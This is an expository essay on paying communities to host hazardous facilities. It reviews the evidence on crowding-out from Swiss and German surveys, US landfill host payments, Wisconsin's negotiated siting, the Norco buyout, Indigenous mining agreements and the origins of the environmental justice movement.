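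Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, trace this crowding-out to two psychological processes. People who feel that a payment is meant to steer them lose the sense of having chosen freely. They may also conclude that their goodwill isn't valued and see less point in offering it. Payment can have the opposite effect, "crowding-in", if people experience it as support for something they already wanted to do.

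A made-up example shows how the bribe effect and crowding-out differ. Suppose a resident expects the repository to cost them $5,000 a year in worry and lost property value, but values doing their share for the country at $6,000 a year. Without payment, they accept it, because they come out $1,000 ahead. The middle column below shows crowding-out, where any payment cuts the value of duty to $1,000. The right-hand column shows the bribe effect, where duty is still worth $6,000 but each dollar of payment causes two dollars' worth of shame.

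| Yearly payment | Money weakens duty | Money feels like a bribe |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$1,000, accepts | +$1,000, accepts |
| $3,000 | −$1,000, refuses | −$2,000, refuses |
| $6,000 | +$2,000, accepts | −$5,000, refuses |

Both effects turn a yes into a no at $3,000, but only the bribe effect keeps it a no at $6,000. A resident who has lost their sense of duty sees the repository as a financial matter, so enough money will persuade them, while a resident who refuses bribes will be more offended by a bigger one. The higher offer in Wolfenschiessen persuaded only one person, which fits the bribe effect better, although people who have just refused an offer may not like to change their answer. The reasons people gave also fit the bribe effect better, although "I can't be bribed" is a flattering thing to say about oneself.

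The crowding-out argument also has a formal version. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, adapt it from a 1997 paper by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee. A resident chooses a level of support, s, that maximises

u(s) = p(s) × (b − e + r) + m(s, r) − c(s)

Here p is the chance that the project goes ahead, which rises with support. If it does, the resident gains a benefit b, suffers a harm e and receives a payment r. The satisfaction of doing one's duty is m, and c is what the resident gives up to support the project, such as time spent campaigning or voting.

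A higher payment raises support if p_s + m_sr is positive and lowers it if the sum is negative. The first term, p_s, is how much a little more support improves the project's chances, and therefore the resident's chances of receiving the money. The second, m_sr, is how much a higher payment changes the satisfaction of giving that extra support. Without crowding-out, m_sr is zero and a higher payment always raises support. With crowding-out, m_sr is negative, and a higher payment lowers support if m_sr is larger in magnitude than p_s.

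By this reasoning, payment is especially likely to backfire in a referendum. One vote is very unlikely to change the result, and a resident who votes no still gets the money if the town votes yes. The first term is therefore tiny, so even a slight loss of moral satisfaction can outweigh it.

Psychologists have argued for decades over how common crowding-out is. In an influential 1994 review of laboratory experiments, Cameron and Pierce concluded that the effect was "largely a myth". According to Frey and Jegen's survey of the field, that review left out nearly 20% of the relevant studies as outliers and included dull tasks, for which people had no motivation to lose. Frey also co-wrote the Wolfenschiessen study, so his survey is not neutral. In 1999, Deci, Koestner and Ryan reanalysed the literature using 68 experiments and found that rewards such as money reliably reduced people's motivation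 for tasks that interested them. These experiments are only indirect evidence about siting because they mostly concern enjoyment of a task, which is not why people accept nuclear waste.

### The town votes yes

After the survey, Wolfenschiessen received a real offer of more than $3 million a year, or about $4,687 per family. In July 1994, three fifths of its voters backed the repository.

Frey and colleagues explain the reversal with a "compensation cycle", in which an offer of money first lowers support and later raises it. Their title alludes to Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Visit*, in which a rich old woman offers her impoverished home town a fortune if someone kills the man who wronged her in her youth. The townspeople refuse indignantly, but then they start buying things on credit, and by the end they have killed him and convinced themselves that it was justice.

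The change in Wolfenschiessen could have a similar but less sinister explanation. An offer looks most like a bribe when it is new. After months of negotiation it becomes an item in the town's budget, and residents can support it as fair treatment for the town instead of as a price for their own consent. Support can also recover under crowding-out, because once the sense of duty has gone, people respond to money in the ordinary way. *Technical safety vs. public involvement?* reports that Wolfenschiessen had low tax revenue and the highest tax rate in the canton, so it also had reason to care about the money.

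The size of the sum doesn't explain the change, since $4,687 per family was within the range the survey had offered. But the survey described a hypothetical payment to people who had just been thinking about their duty, while the town voted on a real proposal after a public campaign.

A simpler reading is that no cycle took place. Support was a little above half every time except when the payment was hypothetical. It was 50.8% in the survey with no payment, about 60% with a real payment in 1994, and 55.3% and 55.6% in the town's votes of 1995 and 2002, although the canton's voters rejected the site both times. The 24.6% who accepted the hypothetical payment may reflect how people respond to a researcher who offers them cash more than how they would vote. One town's history cannot settle which reading is right, but on either, answers to the survey's payment question predicted the vote poorly.

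### What the survey design can and cannot show

The main weakness of the Wolfenschiessen survey is that the same people answered both questions. Respondents who heard the question again with money added could guess what the researchers were interested in, and may have felt they were being tested and answered so as to pass. A comparison group asked only the second question would have shown how much of the drop came from the money and how much from the order of the questions.

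The payment was also hypothetical, so respondents could show integrity by refusing it without giving up any money. This probably exaggerates the bribe effect. In a real vote, refusing would mean losing the payment, which would matter to a household short of money.

A third possible explanation, which does not depend on shame or duty, is that residents take the payment as evidence of danger. They know less about the hazard than the developer does, so an offer of thousands of dollars a year may suggest that the developer knows something worrying. If so, a fall in support is a sensible response to new information, and it requires a different remedy. The developer can change the form of the payment if people fear looking corrupt, but people who see the payment as evidence of danger need a credible account of the risk.

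### Power lines in Germany

Simora and colleagues avoided the problem of asking the same people twice by randomly dividing 6,568 respondents into three groups. All of them read that Germany's move to renewable energy required new power lines, and that planners intended to build one in their immediate vicinity. One group then said how it would vote in a referendum on the line, with no mention of money. Before answering, the second group read that its community would receive €100, €250 or €500 a year per household, which it would have to spend on nature conservation. The third group read that the same sums would go directly to each household.

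Without payment, 66.8% voted in favour. The table shows support in the paid groups.

| Yearly sum per household | Paid to the community | Paid to the household |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| €250 | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| €500 | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| All sums | 65.5% | 62.6% |

Community payment made no detectable difference to support. The researchers had predicted an increase, because money that no individual can keep should leave people's sense of duty intact. Household payment lowered support by about 5 percentage points at €100 and €250, and the smaller drop at €500 could have been chance. It is therefore unclear whether a much larger sum would have raised support.

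The drop is far smaller than the 26 points in Wolfenschiessen. The use of separate groups may be one reason, although the hazard was also milder and the payments were smaller. The drop is also less certain, because when Simora and colleagues excluded city residents, who are unlikely to get a new overhead line, no payment had a statistically significant effect. The smaller sample may partly explain this by making the estimates less precise, but the estimated drops also shrank. The evidence that payment lowers acceptance therefore comes disproportionately from city residents. No version of the analysis showed that payment raises acceptance.

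Respondents who were offered money and voted no could choose one or more reasons. More than half did not want to spoil the landscape, 37% took the payment as a sign that the line would have negative consequences, and only 10% said the payment was too low. The survey did not list bribery as a reason, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from people who felt that someone was trying to buy them. The results do suggest that seeing payment as a warning sign is a serious alternative to the Wolfenschiessen explanation, at least for people who know little about the project.

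### Where payment helped

Other studies have found that money raises support. *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which the prospect of a repository nearby made people less favourable to nuclear power. Bonev and colleagues interpret this as free-riding, since some people want the electricity but not the waste. Economic incentives reduced the free-riding. The incentives were offered to the local population together with a local referendum, which may matter. A payment that residents can vote down looks less like an attempt to control them, and Frey and Jegen expect money to do the least damage when it does not seem controlling.

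The German result may also be partly specific to Germany. Simora and colleagues cite an EU study by Cohen and others, which found that community payments slightly raised acceptance of new power lines in most member countries but lowered it in Germany.

The effect of compensation also seems to depend on what people think a project stands for. *How self interest and symbolic politics shape the effectiveness of compensation* reports an experiment with nearly 600 people in Boston. Compensation raised support for new market-rate housing nearby, but not for affordable housing. The proposed explanation is that affordable housing triggers political attitudes, which lead people to think less about their own finances. A nuclear repository also has a strong political meaning, which could be why money has had so little effect on opinion about it. People might respond to compensation for a data centre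 more as they do for market-rate housing, at least where they see it as just another commercial building.

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* surveyed more than 3,200 American adults and asked those who opposed a local data centre or had no opinion how much money would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would accept only payments above $1 million, according to the university's *Data Center Opinion Project*. The median probably makes support look easier to buy than it is, because it includes people with no opinion, who may need little persuading, and because asking people for a price encourages them to name one. The 22% resemble the Wolfenschiessen residents who refused, since demanding over $1 million can be a way of saying no.

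9colonne's *Italians warming to nuclear power* reports a poll in which 26% of people who were undecided about or opposed to a nuclear plant in their municipality said that compensation would make them more inclined to accept it. People are often bad at predicting their own reactions, but even if these predictions are accurate, about three quarters of the people the developer would need to persuade did not expect money to persuade them.

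### Approving of payment without being swayed by it

Swiss attitudes to payment look much more favorable in a recent poll than in the Wolfenschiessen survey. Nagra, which plans a deep repository in Nördlich Lägern in the canton of Zurich, commissioned the poll. According to gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (2024), 71% of Swiss people agreed that the host region should receive a reward as long as it was not excessive.

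But the poll asked whether payment was right, while Frey and colleagues asked whether people would accept the repository if they were paid. Someone can believe a host region deserves compensation and still vote against the repository, or vote for it without caring about the money. In the same poll, 66% of Swiss people said they would accept a repository where they lived, and 68% of people in the siting region accepted the one planned there, according to The Swiss Times' *68 percent of those affected accept deep geological repository in Stadel ZH* (2024). The poll did not test whether payment affected acceptance.

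Two details are still informative. The first is the condition that the reward should not be "excessive". In ordinary bargaining, people don't object to getting too much, but they might if a very large sum looked like a bribe or a sign of danger, so the condition fits both explanations of the earlier surveys. The second is that approval was lower in the siting region, at 64%, than in the country as a whole, so the people who stood to receive the money were, if anything, less keen on it than those who did not.

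### Trust, and the kind of hazard

Surveys about a proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada suggest that payment has little effect when residents do not trust the organisation responsible for the hazard. In the 1980s the US Department of Energy was considering Yucca Mountain as a site for high-level nuclear waste. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 people in Nevada and 1,201 nationally for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990). Offering yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition to a local repository. In Nevada, willingness to accept it depended mainly on how serious people thought the risk was for future generations and whether they trusted the department to run the site safely.

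Unlike in Wolfenschiessen, payment did not visibly backfire. The crowding-out account would roughly predict this, because residents who distrust a project feel little duty to accept it, so payment has little sense of duty to weaken. It also makes sense that a yearly payment to today's residents did not sway people who worried mainly about their descendants, since even a larger payment would not go to the people they feared for.

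In *The role of compensation in siting hazardous facilities*, Kunreuther and Easterling (1996) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that compensation can win acceptance for relatively benign facilities, such as landfills and prisons. It is much less effective when the public sees a facility as especially risky or doubts its legitimacy, as with nuclear waste repositories. For such facilities, they recommend independent inspections and a local power to shut the facility down, and they warn that some may be unacceptable even then. These conclusions fit the Finnish survey's results on trust and safety.

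### Which payments do better

Cash for individual households has the worst record. It lowered support in Wolfenschiessen and in the German experiment, where payment to the community was merely ineffective. After local opposition helped end a plan to store carbon dioxide under the Dutch town of Barendrecht in 2010, researchers at Leiden University ran experiments on compensation for such projects. *Community compensation for hosting a CCS site* (ter Mors, 2014) reports that both the public and local politicians preferred a compensation fund and measures to improve the local economy over cash for households.

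The public was not keen on a lump sum for the local government either. People responded better when the researchers tied the sum to safety in another area, for example by suggesting that the town could spend it on traffic lights at a dangerous junction. A safety measure seems a more fitting return for a safety risk than money does, and people felt less negative emotion about the exchange. This finding is useful for designing agreements, but it is uncomfortable that part of the improvement comes from how the offer sounds, since the traffic lights don't make the stored gas any safer and the developer spends no more than before. Ter Mors also found that people valued a fair say in deciding the compensation, which is harder to fake.

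Eurajoki's old people's home and the Swedish road and college projects follow this pattern. They were visible, the whole municipality could use them, and nobody received a personal payment they might have to justify to their neighbours. Guarantees may work better, although none of these experiments tested them. In the 2024 Swiss poll, 53% of people in the siting region thought that property values were likely to fall. A promise to cover that loss would pay out only if values fell, so it is harder to mistake for a bribe. It could also reassure people about the risk, because a company that expected large losses would be reluctant to promise to cover them.

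The evidence on timing is weaker. In 2014, ter Mors still considered it an open question whether it matters if an offer comes before or after a site is chosen. Kunreuther and Easterling propose settling safety standards first and then inviting communities to volunteer in return for compensation. That order makes sense if a large share of refusers take money as a warning, because an offer that arrives with the first news of a project gives residents little else to judge the danger by. The compensation cycle suggests a different reason for patience, since the first angry reaction to an offer may not last. A developer could use this as an excuse to keep asking until a tired town gives in. A community is better protected if it can set the pace and refuse at the end.

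## What have communities near landfills, chemical plants and mines been paid, and were the promises kept?

The payments in most of these surveys were hypothetical, but American landfill companies do pay the places that host them, and the sums vary enormously. In 1996 a city in Virginia received $5,000 in donations to the YMCA and other local programmes, while a city in California collected more than $20 million.

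### What sets the price of a landfill

Jenkins, Maguire and Morgan, economists at the US Environmental Protection Agency, tried to explain such differences in *Host Community Compensation and Municipal Solid Waste Landfills* (2002) by studying the 104 largest privately owned landfills in the country. New federal rules had required liners, drainage systems and long-term monitoring, and much of the cost was the same for a small landfill as for a big one. The number of American landfills fell from almost 8,000 in 1988 to about 2,300 in 2002. Most of the landfills they studied took waste from other states.

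In 1997 interviewers reached a knowledgeable local official by telephone for 90 of the landfills. A landfill can pay its city and its county separately, so the researchers counted each government as its own case, for a total of 142.

Hosts received nothing at 52% of the landfills in the study. The average payment, counting the zeros, was about $750,000 a year, so the hosts that were paid averaged about $1.6 million. A few very large deals raise that figure. One Californian city received $20 million a year, almost a fifth of all the money in the study. No landfill in the sample took more than 6,000 tons a day, so the city was paid at least $9 a ton. The few states that set a minimum fee required $1 a ton.

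The most common arrangement was a fee per ton, which 31% of hosts received. Some hosts received gifts (16%) or free waste collection, disposal or recycling (11%), often on top of a fee.

These totals are approximate. Officials often knew what the company had given but not what it was worth, so the researchers estimated the value. They valued one city's 1990 collection truck at $54,000 by looking up the price of a six-year-old truck. Their estimate for a landfill company's offer to buy every house within 800 feet is less reliable. They converted 800 feet to 0.15 miles, multiplied that by the number of houses per square mile, and got 53 houses, worth $3.7 million. This treats a distance as an area, and it counts the full price of the houses as a gift, although the company would own them afterwards.

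The table below gives the estimated effect of each feature on the yearly payment when the other features stay the same.

| Feature of the landfill or its host | Difference in yearly payment |
|---|---|
| State law sets a minimum fee | +$1,771,000 |
| The landfill replaces an older one in the same community | +$1,256,000 |
| The landfill accepts scrap tyres | +$477,000 |
| Citizens took part in the negotiations | +$441,000 |
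| One of the three biggest operators owns the landfill | +$234,000 |
| Each extra mile to the nearest housing subdivision | +$231,000 |
| The host is in the South, not the Midwest | −$450,000 |
| The host is a county, not a city | −$509,000 |
| The host is in the Northeast, not the Midwest | −$770,000 |

The payments only partly fit the idea that hosts are compensated for harm. Hosts received more when a landfill accepted tyres, which can float to the surface after burial, where they may catch fire and attract mosquitoes. But hosts also received more when the nearest housing was further away, which should reduce the harm. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that skilled negotiators won both a higher fee and a more distant site.

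The estimate for state minimum fees matters most to anyone drafting a law. Georgia, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania required private landfills to pay their hosts at least $1 a ton. At the study's average of about 2,200 tons a day, that minimum would come to roughly $800,000 a year, less than half the estimated effect. Jenkins and colleagues think that towns also learn from such a law that payment is normal and that they can ask for more. But the estimate rests on only about nine cases, and Massachusetts and Pennsylvania are both in the Northeast, where payments were otherwise lower. For a town in Pennsylvania, the combined effect of the minimum-fee law and the Northeast location is a gain of about $1 million.

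The link between citizen participation and payment is harder to interpret. A town with organised and confident residents would probably have bargained well anyway, and the prospect of a large sum may itself bring residents to the meetings. The statistical evidence is also weaker than for the two largest effects when cities and counties are analysed together, although participation was linked to higher payments when each was analysed separately. Past experience of hosting has a clearer link with payment. Communities that already had a landfill received far more, even though they might be expected to mind a new one less, perhaps because residents could describe the smell and the lorries from experience.

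Race and income made no detectable difference to what communities received in the main analysis, or among cities alone. Among counties, those with more non-white residents received less and those with higher median incomes received more, but so did those with more poverty. The county analysis has only 71 cases and lacks a statistical correction used in the main one, so its results are only suggestive. These data cannot show whether companies choose poorer places to begin with.

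The sample also includes only places where a company built a landfill. It leaves out towns where a developer met resistance and gave up, and willing towns that never received an offer. If developers gave up in many towns, the typical American town would want considerably more than these figures suggest, or would not agree at any price.

### Wisconsin's success and Massachusetts' failure

State law can also change who has to bargain. In 1981 Wisconsin replaced the local veto over landfills with a right for towns to negotiate. The state reviews whether a proposed landfill is technically sound, while the developer and a local committee negotiate over its effects on the community. If they cannot agree, an arbitrator decides.

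Towns that cannot refuse a landfill still have some bargaining power, because the developer loses time and money while the talks drag on. Neither side knows what an arbitrator will decide, which gives both another reason to settle. *Negotiated Compensation for Solid-Waste Disposal Facility Siting* (Nieves, Himmelberger and colleagues, 1992) reports that the state had "unusual success" in siting landfills after the law passed.

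*Compensation for Risks* (Himmelberger, Ratick and White, 1991) examined 24 of the agreements, negotiated between 1983 and 1988, and found that payment relative to a landfill's capacity was higher where more residents were poor. One might fear the opposite from O'Hare's auction, where poor towns could underbid richer ones. But in Wisconsin the developer picked a site first and then had to negotiate with whoever lived there, so towns weren't bidding against each other.

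Nieves and colleagues found that a landfill with twice the capacity paid more, but less than twice as much, which gives developers one more reason to build big. Communities that accepted free or cheap waste disposal also received more in total. A town that produces 5,000 tons of rubbish a year and would otherwise pay $33 a ton for disposal, the average charge in the study by Jenkins and colleagues, would save $165,000 if disposal were free. If burying the extra rubbish costs the operator $10 a ton, it spends only $50,000 to provide that benefit, so it can offer more in this form than in cash.

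Besides money, these agreements covered opening hours, types of waste, lighting, lorry routes, screening and the use of the site after it closes, according to *'Bribes' work in Wisconsin*, a Waste Age article that came from the country's largest waste company.

Richman's *Mandating Negotiations to Solve the NIMBY Problem* describes a dispute in Wisconsin. Browning-Ferris Industries wanted to expand a landfill near Madison from 22 to 44 acres and start accepting household waste. Residents worried about traffic and smells. The nearby airport feared that the waste would attract birds into the path of its planes, and the insurer American Family, whose headquarters were 4,700 feet away, sued. State officials declared the expansion safe but admitted a few months later that it might have costs.

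After six months without progress, the company turned to the state's siting process. It could then negotiate with a single committee of the affected municipalities, and everyone had a deadline because the state had scheduled weeks of public hearings for the autumn of 1992. The sides made concessions in October and signed an agreement in February 1993. The company could expand, but only for industrial waste, which would not attract birds. It also agreed to limit the landfill's height and the number of daily lorry trips, plant trees, and set up a standing group with its neighbours.

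Richman considers this a success and credits the process with sparing Madison a severe shortage of landfill space. That may be too generous, because the state had forecast that towns in the area would need more room for their waste, and the company gave up accepting household waste to get the deal. The expansion could help with household waste only indirectly, by drawing industrial waste away from other landfills.

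The Massachusetts hazardous waste act has a much worse record. In its first twelve years developers made five proposals, and none reached construction. One came from Clean Harbors, which ran a hazardous waste transfer station in Braintree, near Boston, and wanted to add an incinerator. In October 1987 state regulators called the plan "feasible and deserving", and the nearby municipalities formed a committee to negotiate. Two years later the committee withdrew. Its members lobbied politicians instead, and by September 1990 all five candidates for governor opposed the incinerator. The state council that had twice approved the project then reversed itself, and Clean Harbors gave up without ever bargaining with the committee.

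O'Hare and Sanderson later gave three reasons for the failure. Many neighbours did not believe the process could lead to anything they would accept, political leaders did nothing to defend it, and state agencies did a poor job of helping people understand the health risks. This is fairly candid for the act's designers, although they put most of the blame on how people applied the act and little on its design.

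Richman adds that the hazard was harder to negotiate about in Braintree, which faced a new activity on which the scientific studies disagreed. People in Madison were arguing about a larger version of something they already lived with. This fits Kunreuther and Easterling's distinction between landfills and more feared facilities.

The Wisconsin and Massachusetts laws have never had a fair comparison. Both required negotiation and provided for arbitration, but Wisconsin's successes came from ordinary landfills and Massachusetts' failures from hazardous waste. Wisconsin's process also covers hazardous waste, so a proposal for an incinerator there would have been a better test. The Braintree case does show that a legal duty to negotiate is weak if one side can walk out and win elsewhere. That didn't happen in Madison, Wisconsin, perhaps partly because the neighbours thought they could gain something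 worthwhile from the talks.

### Norco, where the neighbours wanted to leave

People who live beside a chemical plant often face a different choice, because the plant is already there. Diamond was a Black neighbourhood of four streets in Norco, Louisiana, next to a plant Shell built in the 1950s. A gas leak in 1973 caused an explosion that killed two residents, and an accident in 1988 killed seven workers. According to a case history from Swarthmore College, resident Margie Richard founded Concerned Citizens of Norco in 1989, and the group asked Shell to pay for the whole neighbourhood to move.

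Shell had been buying houses there since 1970, one at a time, for about $27,000 each. Residents said that similar houses just outside Norco sold for nearly $110,000 and that nobody else would buy theirs because they were so close to the plant. A group of 250 residents sued in 1993 to make Shell relocate them. Their lawyer asked for money instead, and they lost the case in 1997.

The offers improved after that defeat. In September 2000 Shell proposed to buy out two of the four streets. Residents objected that this would split up families, and they were still objecting in April 2002, according to *Activists dissatisfied with buyout proposal* (Gray, 2002). In October 2000 activists published a report on the company's purchases, and Shell then raised its minimum price to $50,000. In June 2002 it extended the offer to the whole neighbourhood, at a minimum of $80,000 for a house and $50,000 for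 a trailer. Residents who preferred to stay could take an interest-free home improvement loan of up to $25,000, which Shell would write off over five years, according to the website of POV's television documentary about the dispute, *Fenceline* (2002).

Shell's minimum price had roughly tripled in less than two years, most likely because the residents had campaigned. They had taken air samples with home-made equipment and filmed the plant's flares, and an organiser who worked with them contributed to 61 news stories. In November 2000 Richard met Shell's managers at a climate conference in The Hague and asked whether they would like to breathe from a bag of air collected beside a Shell plant in Nigeria. As with the landfills, what the hosts received depended heavily on how well they could press their case.

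Shell spent $30 million on the buyout, which covered about 160 houses and mobile homes and 30 vacant lots. Even if all 160 homes had been houses bought at the minimum price, they would have cost only $12.8 million, so either many residents received much more or the total includes other expenses.

Shell's promise to buy homes was easy to keep because it had to pay each seller only once. Sellers then moved away and did not need to trust the company afterwards. Residents who stayed could take part in Shell's Good Neighbor Initiative, a set of programmes meant to improve life in Norco. But the joint statement that Shell and the residents' group signed contains no emission limits, audits, penalties or house prices, and its only provision for later problems is a commitment to "continuing dialogue".

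Strictly, a good neighbour agreement is a contract that commits a plant to specific duties towards the people around it, such as cutting emissions or letting them inspect the site. Norco shows how such a contract differs from a company programme, which the company can redesign or end when it likes.

Sasol, another chemical company, started earlier when it planned a large expansion near Mossville and Brentwood, also in Louisiana. In 2013 it offered to buy homes there for more than their market value because the new plant would be much closer to them, according to American Press' *Sasol buyout program detailed for Police Jury* (2013). Paying before the expansion lets residents leave before they bear the extra risk. But a buyout also breaks up the community it compensates, leaving those who stay with fewer neighbours.

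### Agreements with mining companies

A mine has to be built where the ore is, so a company can't choose the site where people object least. In Canada and Australia, much of the ore lies under the traditional lands of Indigenous peoples, and mining companies now commonly sign impact and benefit agreements, which are contracts with the Indigenous groups whose land a mine will affect.

The group usually receives money, along with commitments on jobs, training and contracts for local firms. An agreement may also protect sacred sites and give the group a role in environmental monitoring. In return, the company gets access to the land and some assurance that the group will not fight the project.

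Whether a community receives a share of sales or a share of profit determines who bears the risk of a bad year. A hypothetical mine that sells $500 million of ore and spends $450 million to produce it could pay the community 1% of sales or 10% of profit. Either would come to $5 million in an ordinary year.

| | Sales | Costs | 1% of sales | 10% of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | $500m | $450m | $5m | $5m |
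| Ore price falls by a tenth | $450m | $450m | $4.5m | $0 |
| Ordinary year, with a new $20m fee to the parent company | $500m | $470m | $5m | $3m |

With a share of profit, the group's payments depend on the ore price and, as the bottom row shows, on the company's accounting. A fee paid to the company's own parent lowers reported profit without making the owners poorer. A share of sales is much harder to reduce this way, although a company could still sell its ore to an affiliate at a low price.

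Many agreements are also confidential, which matters as much as the money. A group can't find out what its neighbours received, and this may reduce what it is paid. In the landfill study, hosts received more where a law had made it public knowledge that companies pay. Secrecy also makes the agreements hard to study. Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh, an Australian political scientist who has advised Aboriginal organisations on mining negotiations, could see some agreements for his research only if he published nothing that would identify them.

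Some agreements also limit the group's right to object. A group might, for example, promise not to oppose the mine's permits at public hearings or in court. O'Faircheallaigh (2021), in *Explaining outcomes from negotiated agreements in Australia and Canada*, reports that some agreements significantly restrict the use of such legal rights while others do not restrict it at all. The company values this promise because it removes the risk of delay. A less obvious drawback for the group is that it gives up one of the cheapest ways to punish a broken promise, objecting to the company's next permit, and may be left with only a lawsuit.

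The results vary just as widely. Some groups have gained substantial income, a real role in environmental management and better protection for their heritage than the law alone gives them. Others have gained little money or protection. O'Faircheallaigh attributes the difference mainly to political mobilisation, meaning how well a group organises and applies pressure, rather than to flaws in the agreements themselves or differences between legal systems. The conclusion draws on four case studies from Australia and Canada and on O'Faircheallaigh's long experience of the subject, which includes an earlier book on 45 Australian negotiations.

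The Norco case supports the emphasis on mobilisation, since the residents lost in court and won through publicity. The landfill evidence weighs against the idea that the law matters little, because minimum-fee laws had the largest estimated effect of anything Jenkins and colleagues measured. The two findings are compatible if the law sets a minimum payment and how much more a community gets depends on how well it organises. Well-organised groups may also have been better off to begin with, in which case their resources explain some of their success.

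### Few agreements planned for their own enforcement

For *Implementation* (2002), O'Faircheallaigh read 20 Australian and 18 Canadian agreements on mines and pipelines, most from the 1990s, and checked whether they contained provisions that would help the parties carry them out.

| What the agreement contains | Agreements out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Provision for a formal review of its terms | 17 |
| Money for putting the agreement into effect | 7 |
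| Money for the joint committee, beyond the cost of meetings | 5 |
| A specific penalty for breaking a commitment | 1 |
| Separate money to pay for a review | 0 |

The sample was not random, because nobody has a full list of such agreements, but it included some of the largest and best-known projects of the decade in both countries. The figures cover the terms of the contracts, not whether companies kept them. A company may keep a promise even if there is no penalty for breaking it, and some agreements in both countries have brought large benefits over long periods.

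Still, there were signs of failure. In 2000 an Aboriginal group obtained a court injunction over a developer's alleged failure to protect the group's heritage along a gas pipeline in New South Wales, and other groups had started legal action in Western Australia. MinErAL's *Realising Indigenous Rights* (2020), which describes a research project on the subject, still referred to major problems in both countries. It noted that almost no research had involved the Indigenous parties in finding out why the problems occurred, so nobody can say what proportion of the promises companies have kept.

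The contracts' wording made some promises almost impossible to break. An agreement would typically commit the company to "maximise" Indigenous employment, or to act "as far as is practicable". If a mine with 200 workers hires five Indigenous people, the company can say that five was the maximum practicable. If it had promised to hire 40 by the third year, hiring only five by then would break the promise.

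O'Faircheallaigh attributes these gaps to the conditions under which people negotiate. Indigenous groups are often short of money and staff, and they concentrate on getting a deal signed. Australian law can leave them only six months to negotiate if the other side opts for arbitration. Many of the drafters are outside advisers who build their reputations by closing deals and have left by the time problems appear. O'Faircheallaigh has seen this himself as an adviser to Aboriginal organisations. He recommends that groups develop their own negotiators, so that the people who make the promises are also affected by the results.

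### What made promises enforceable

The simplest safeguard is to be clear about who has promised what to whom. According to the Wisconsin Department of Administration's *Negotiated Settlement*, an agreement in that state binds the municipalities only if the governing body of every town, city or village where the facility will stand has approved it, and is otherwise void. This protects the developer from new demands later and lets residents know who can complain if the company breaks its word. It also helps if the people named have authority. One Canadian mining agreement put the company's chief executive, the chief of the Indigenous band and two senior civil servants on its management committee, along with an independent chair, and did not let them send deputies.

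If the parties reach an agreement before the state decides whether a landfill is feasible, Wisconsin law also requires the state's conditions to be at least as strict as the corresponding terms of the agreement. Where the two overlap, a company that breaks the agreement also breaks its permit, so the town does not have to rely on its own lawyers to enforce the agreement.

Promises are also easier to enforce when ordinary people can see whether the company is keeping them. Anyone near the Madison landfill could count lorries and look at its height. Payments are harder to check, even when the formula is simple. Some officials Jenkins and colleagues interviewed knew their town received $1 a ton but could not say how much that came to in a year. Officials who don't know the total can't notice an underpayment, so the town needs the right to see the weighbridge records. A group with a share of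 a mine's profits needs much more information, because it has to check the costs too.

Agreements also need a consequence for broken promises. In 37 of the 38 mining agreements the only remedy was to sue for breach of contract, which is expensive, slow and likely to sour a relationship that may be bringing other benefits. Suppose a company can save $600,000 a year by not training the 40 local workers it promised to hire. If suing would cost the group $500,000 for a 40% chance of recovering the $600,000, the group could expect to recover only $240,000, so suing would not be worthwhile, and the company knows it. A fixed penalty of $20,000 a year for each missing worker would cost the company $800,000, so training them would be cheaper. The one agreement with a sanction was milder. It required the developer to spend more on an activity if it missed the goal, which has the advantage of putting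 the money where the failure was.

Long agreements also need a way to change. A fixed fee of $1 a ton loses almost half its value in twenty years at 3% inflation. Jenkins and colleagues note that a town can press for new terms at any time by threatening a lawsuit or bad publicity, but the threat is weaker once the company no longer needs the town's goodwill. A scheduled review takes place whether or not the company needs that goodwill. But none of the 17 mining agreements with a review clause specified who should take part or what should happen to the findings, so a review could easily leave the agreement unchanged.

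Communities are safest when they have the money before they need it. Diamond's residents were paid when they sold their property. Payments that depend on future production stop when production does, but a closed landfill or mine can go on causing harm for decades. Some agreements also fund their own administration. Under one from the early 1990s, the developer and the Canadian government together provided C$335,000 a year, rising with inflation, for administration, monitoring and review. Setting money aside does not ensure that it is distributed, though. Several of the trusts that Australian agreements had created to distribute payments were still not operating in 2002, including one from 1997.

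## Why do environmental-justice critics object, and what do defenders reply?

Stronger contracts would have prevented many of the failures in the mining agreements. But many critics in the environmental justice movement, which campaigns against the concentration of pollution and hazards in poor and minority communities, would oppose a host agreement even if the company kept every term.

### How the movement began

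In 1979 residents of a mostly Black neighbourhood in Houston sued to stop a landfill near their homes and a mostly Black school. A federal court refused to halt the work. Plaintiffs in such cases under the US Constitution have to prove that officials meant to discriminate, and by 1993 no such siting suit had succeeded, according to Been.

In 1982 North Carolina began burying soil contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, in Warren County, which was poor and mostly Black. Protesters blocked the lorries and police arrested more than 500 people. The state filled the landfill anyway, but the protests drew national attention and prompted two studies.

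In 1983, Congress's General Accounting Office found that three of the four large commercial hazardous waste landfills in the Southeast were in mostly Black communities. Four landfills are too few to establish a pattern, but in 1987 the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, published a national study. It reported that three in five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in communities with uncontrolled toxic waste dumps, a concentration the church thought was very unlikely to be due to chance. The study's director, Benjamin Chavis, called the pattern "environmental racism".

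The movement also had evidence of how officials and companies chose sites. In 1984 consultants advised California's waste board to keep incinerators at least five miles from middle-class and wealthy neighbourhoods, because people there were best able to fight them. In North Carolina, a state contractor was looking for a site for low-level radioactive waste from eight southern states. Its public relations and economic development staff drove past the 21 remaining candidate sites, wrote down their impressions, and then voted on the sites. Their votes counted as much as those of the technical staff.

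Heiman (1996), in *Waste Management and Risk Assessment*, reproduces the notes on 13 of these sites. The staff described five as wealthy or affluent and dropped all of them. They described another five as distressed or depressed and kept four, including one with major wetlands, dropping the fifth because its buffer zone would have broken a state rule. The notes became public through a county that had gone to court over the search, and Heiman is an adviser to the movement, so the eight sites left out may fit the pattern less well. Even so, it is hard to see why the neighbours' wealth would matter if a site were safe.

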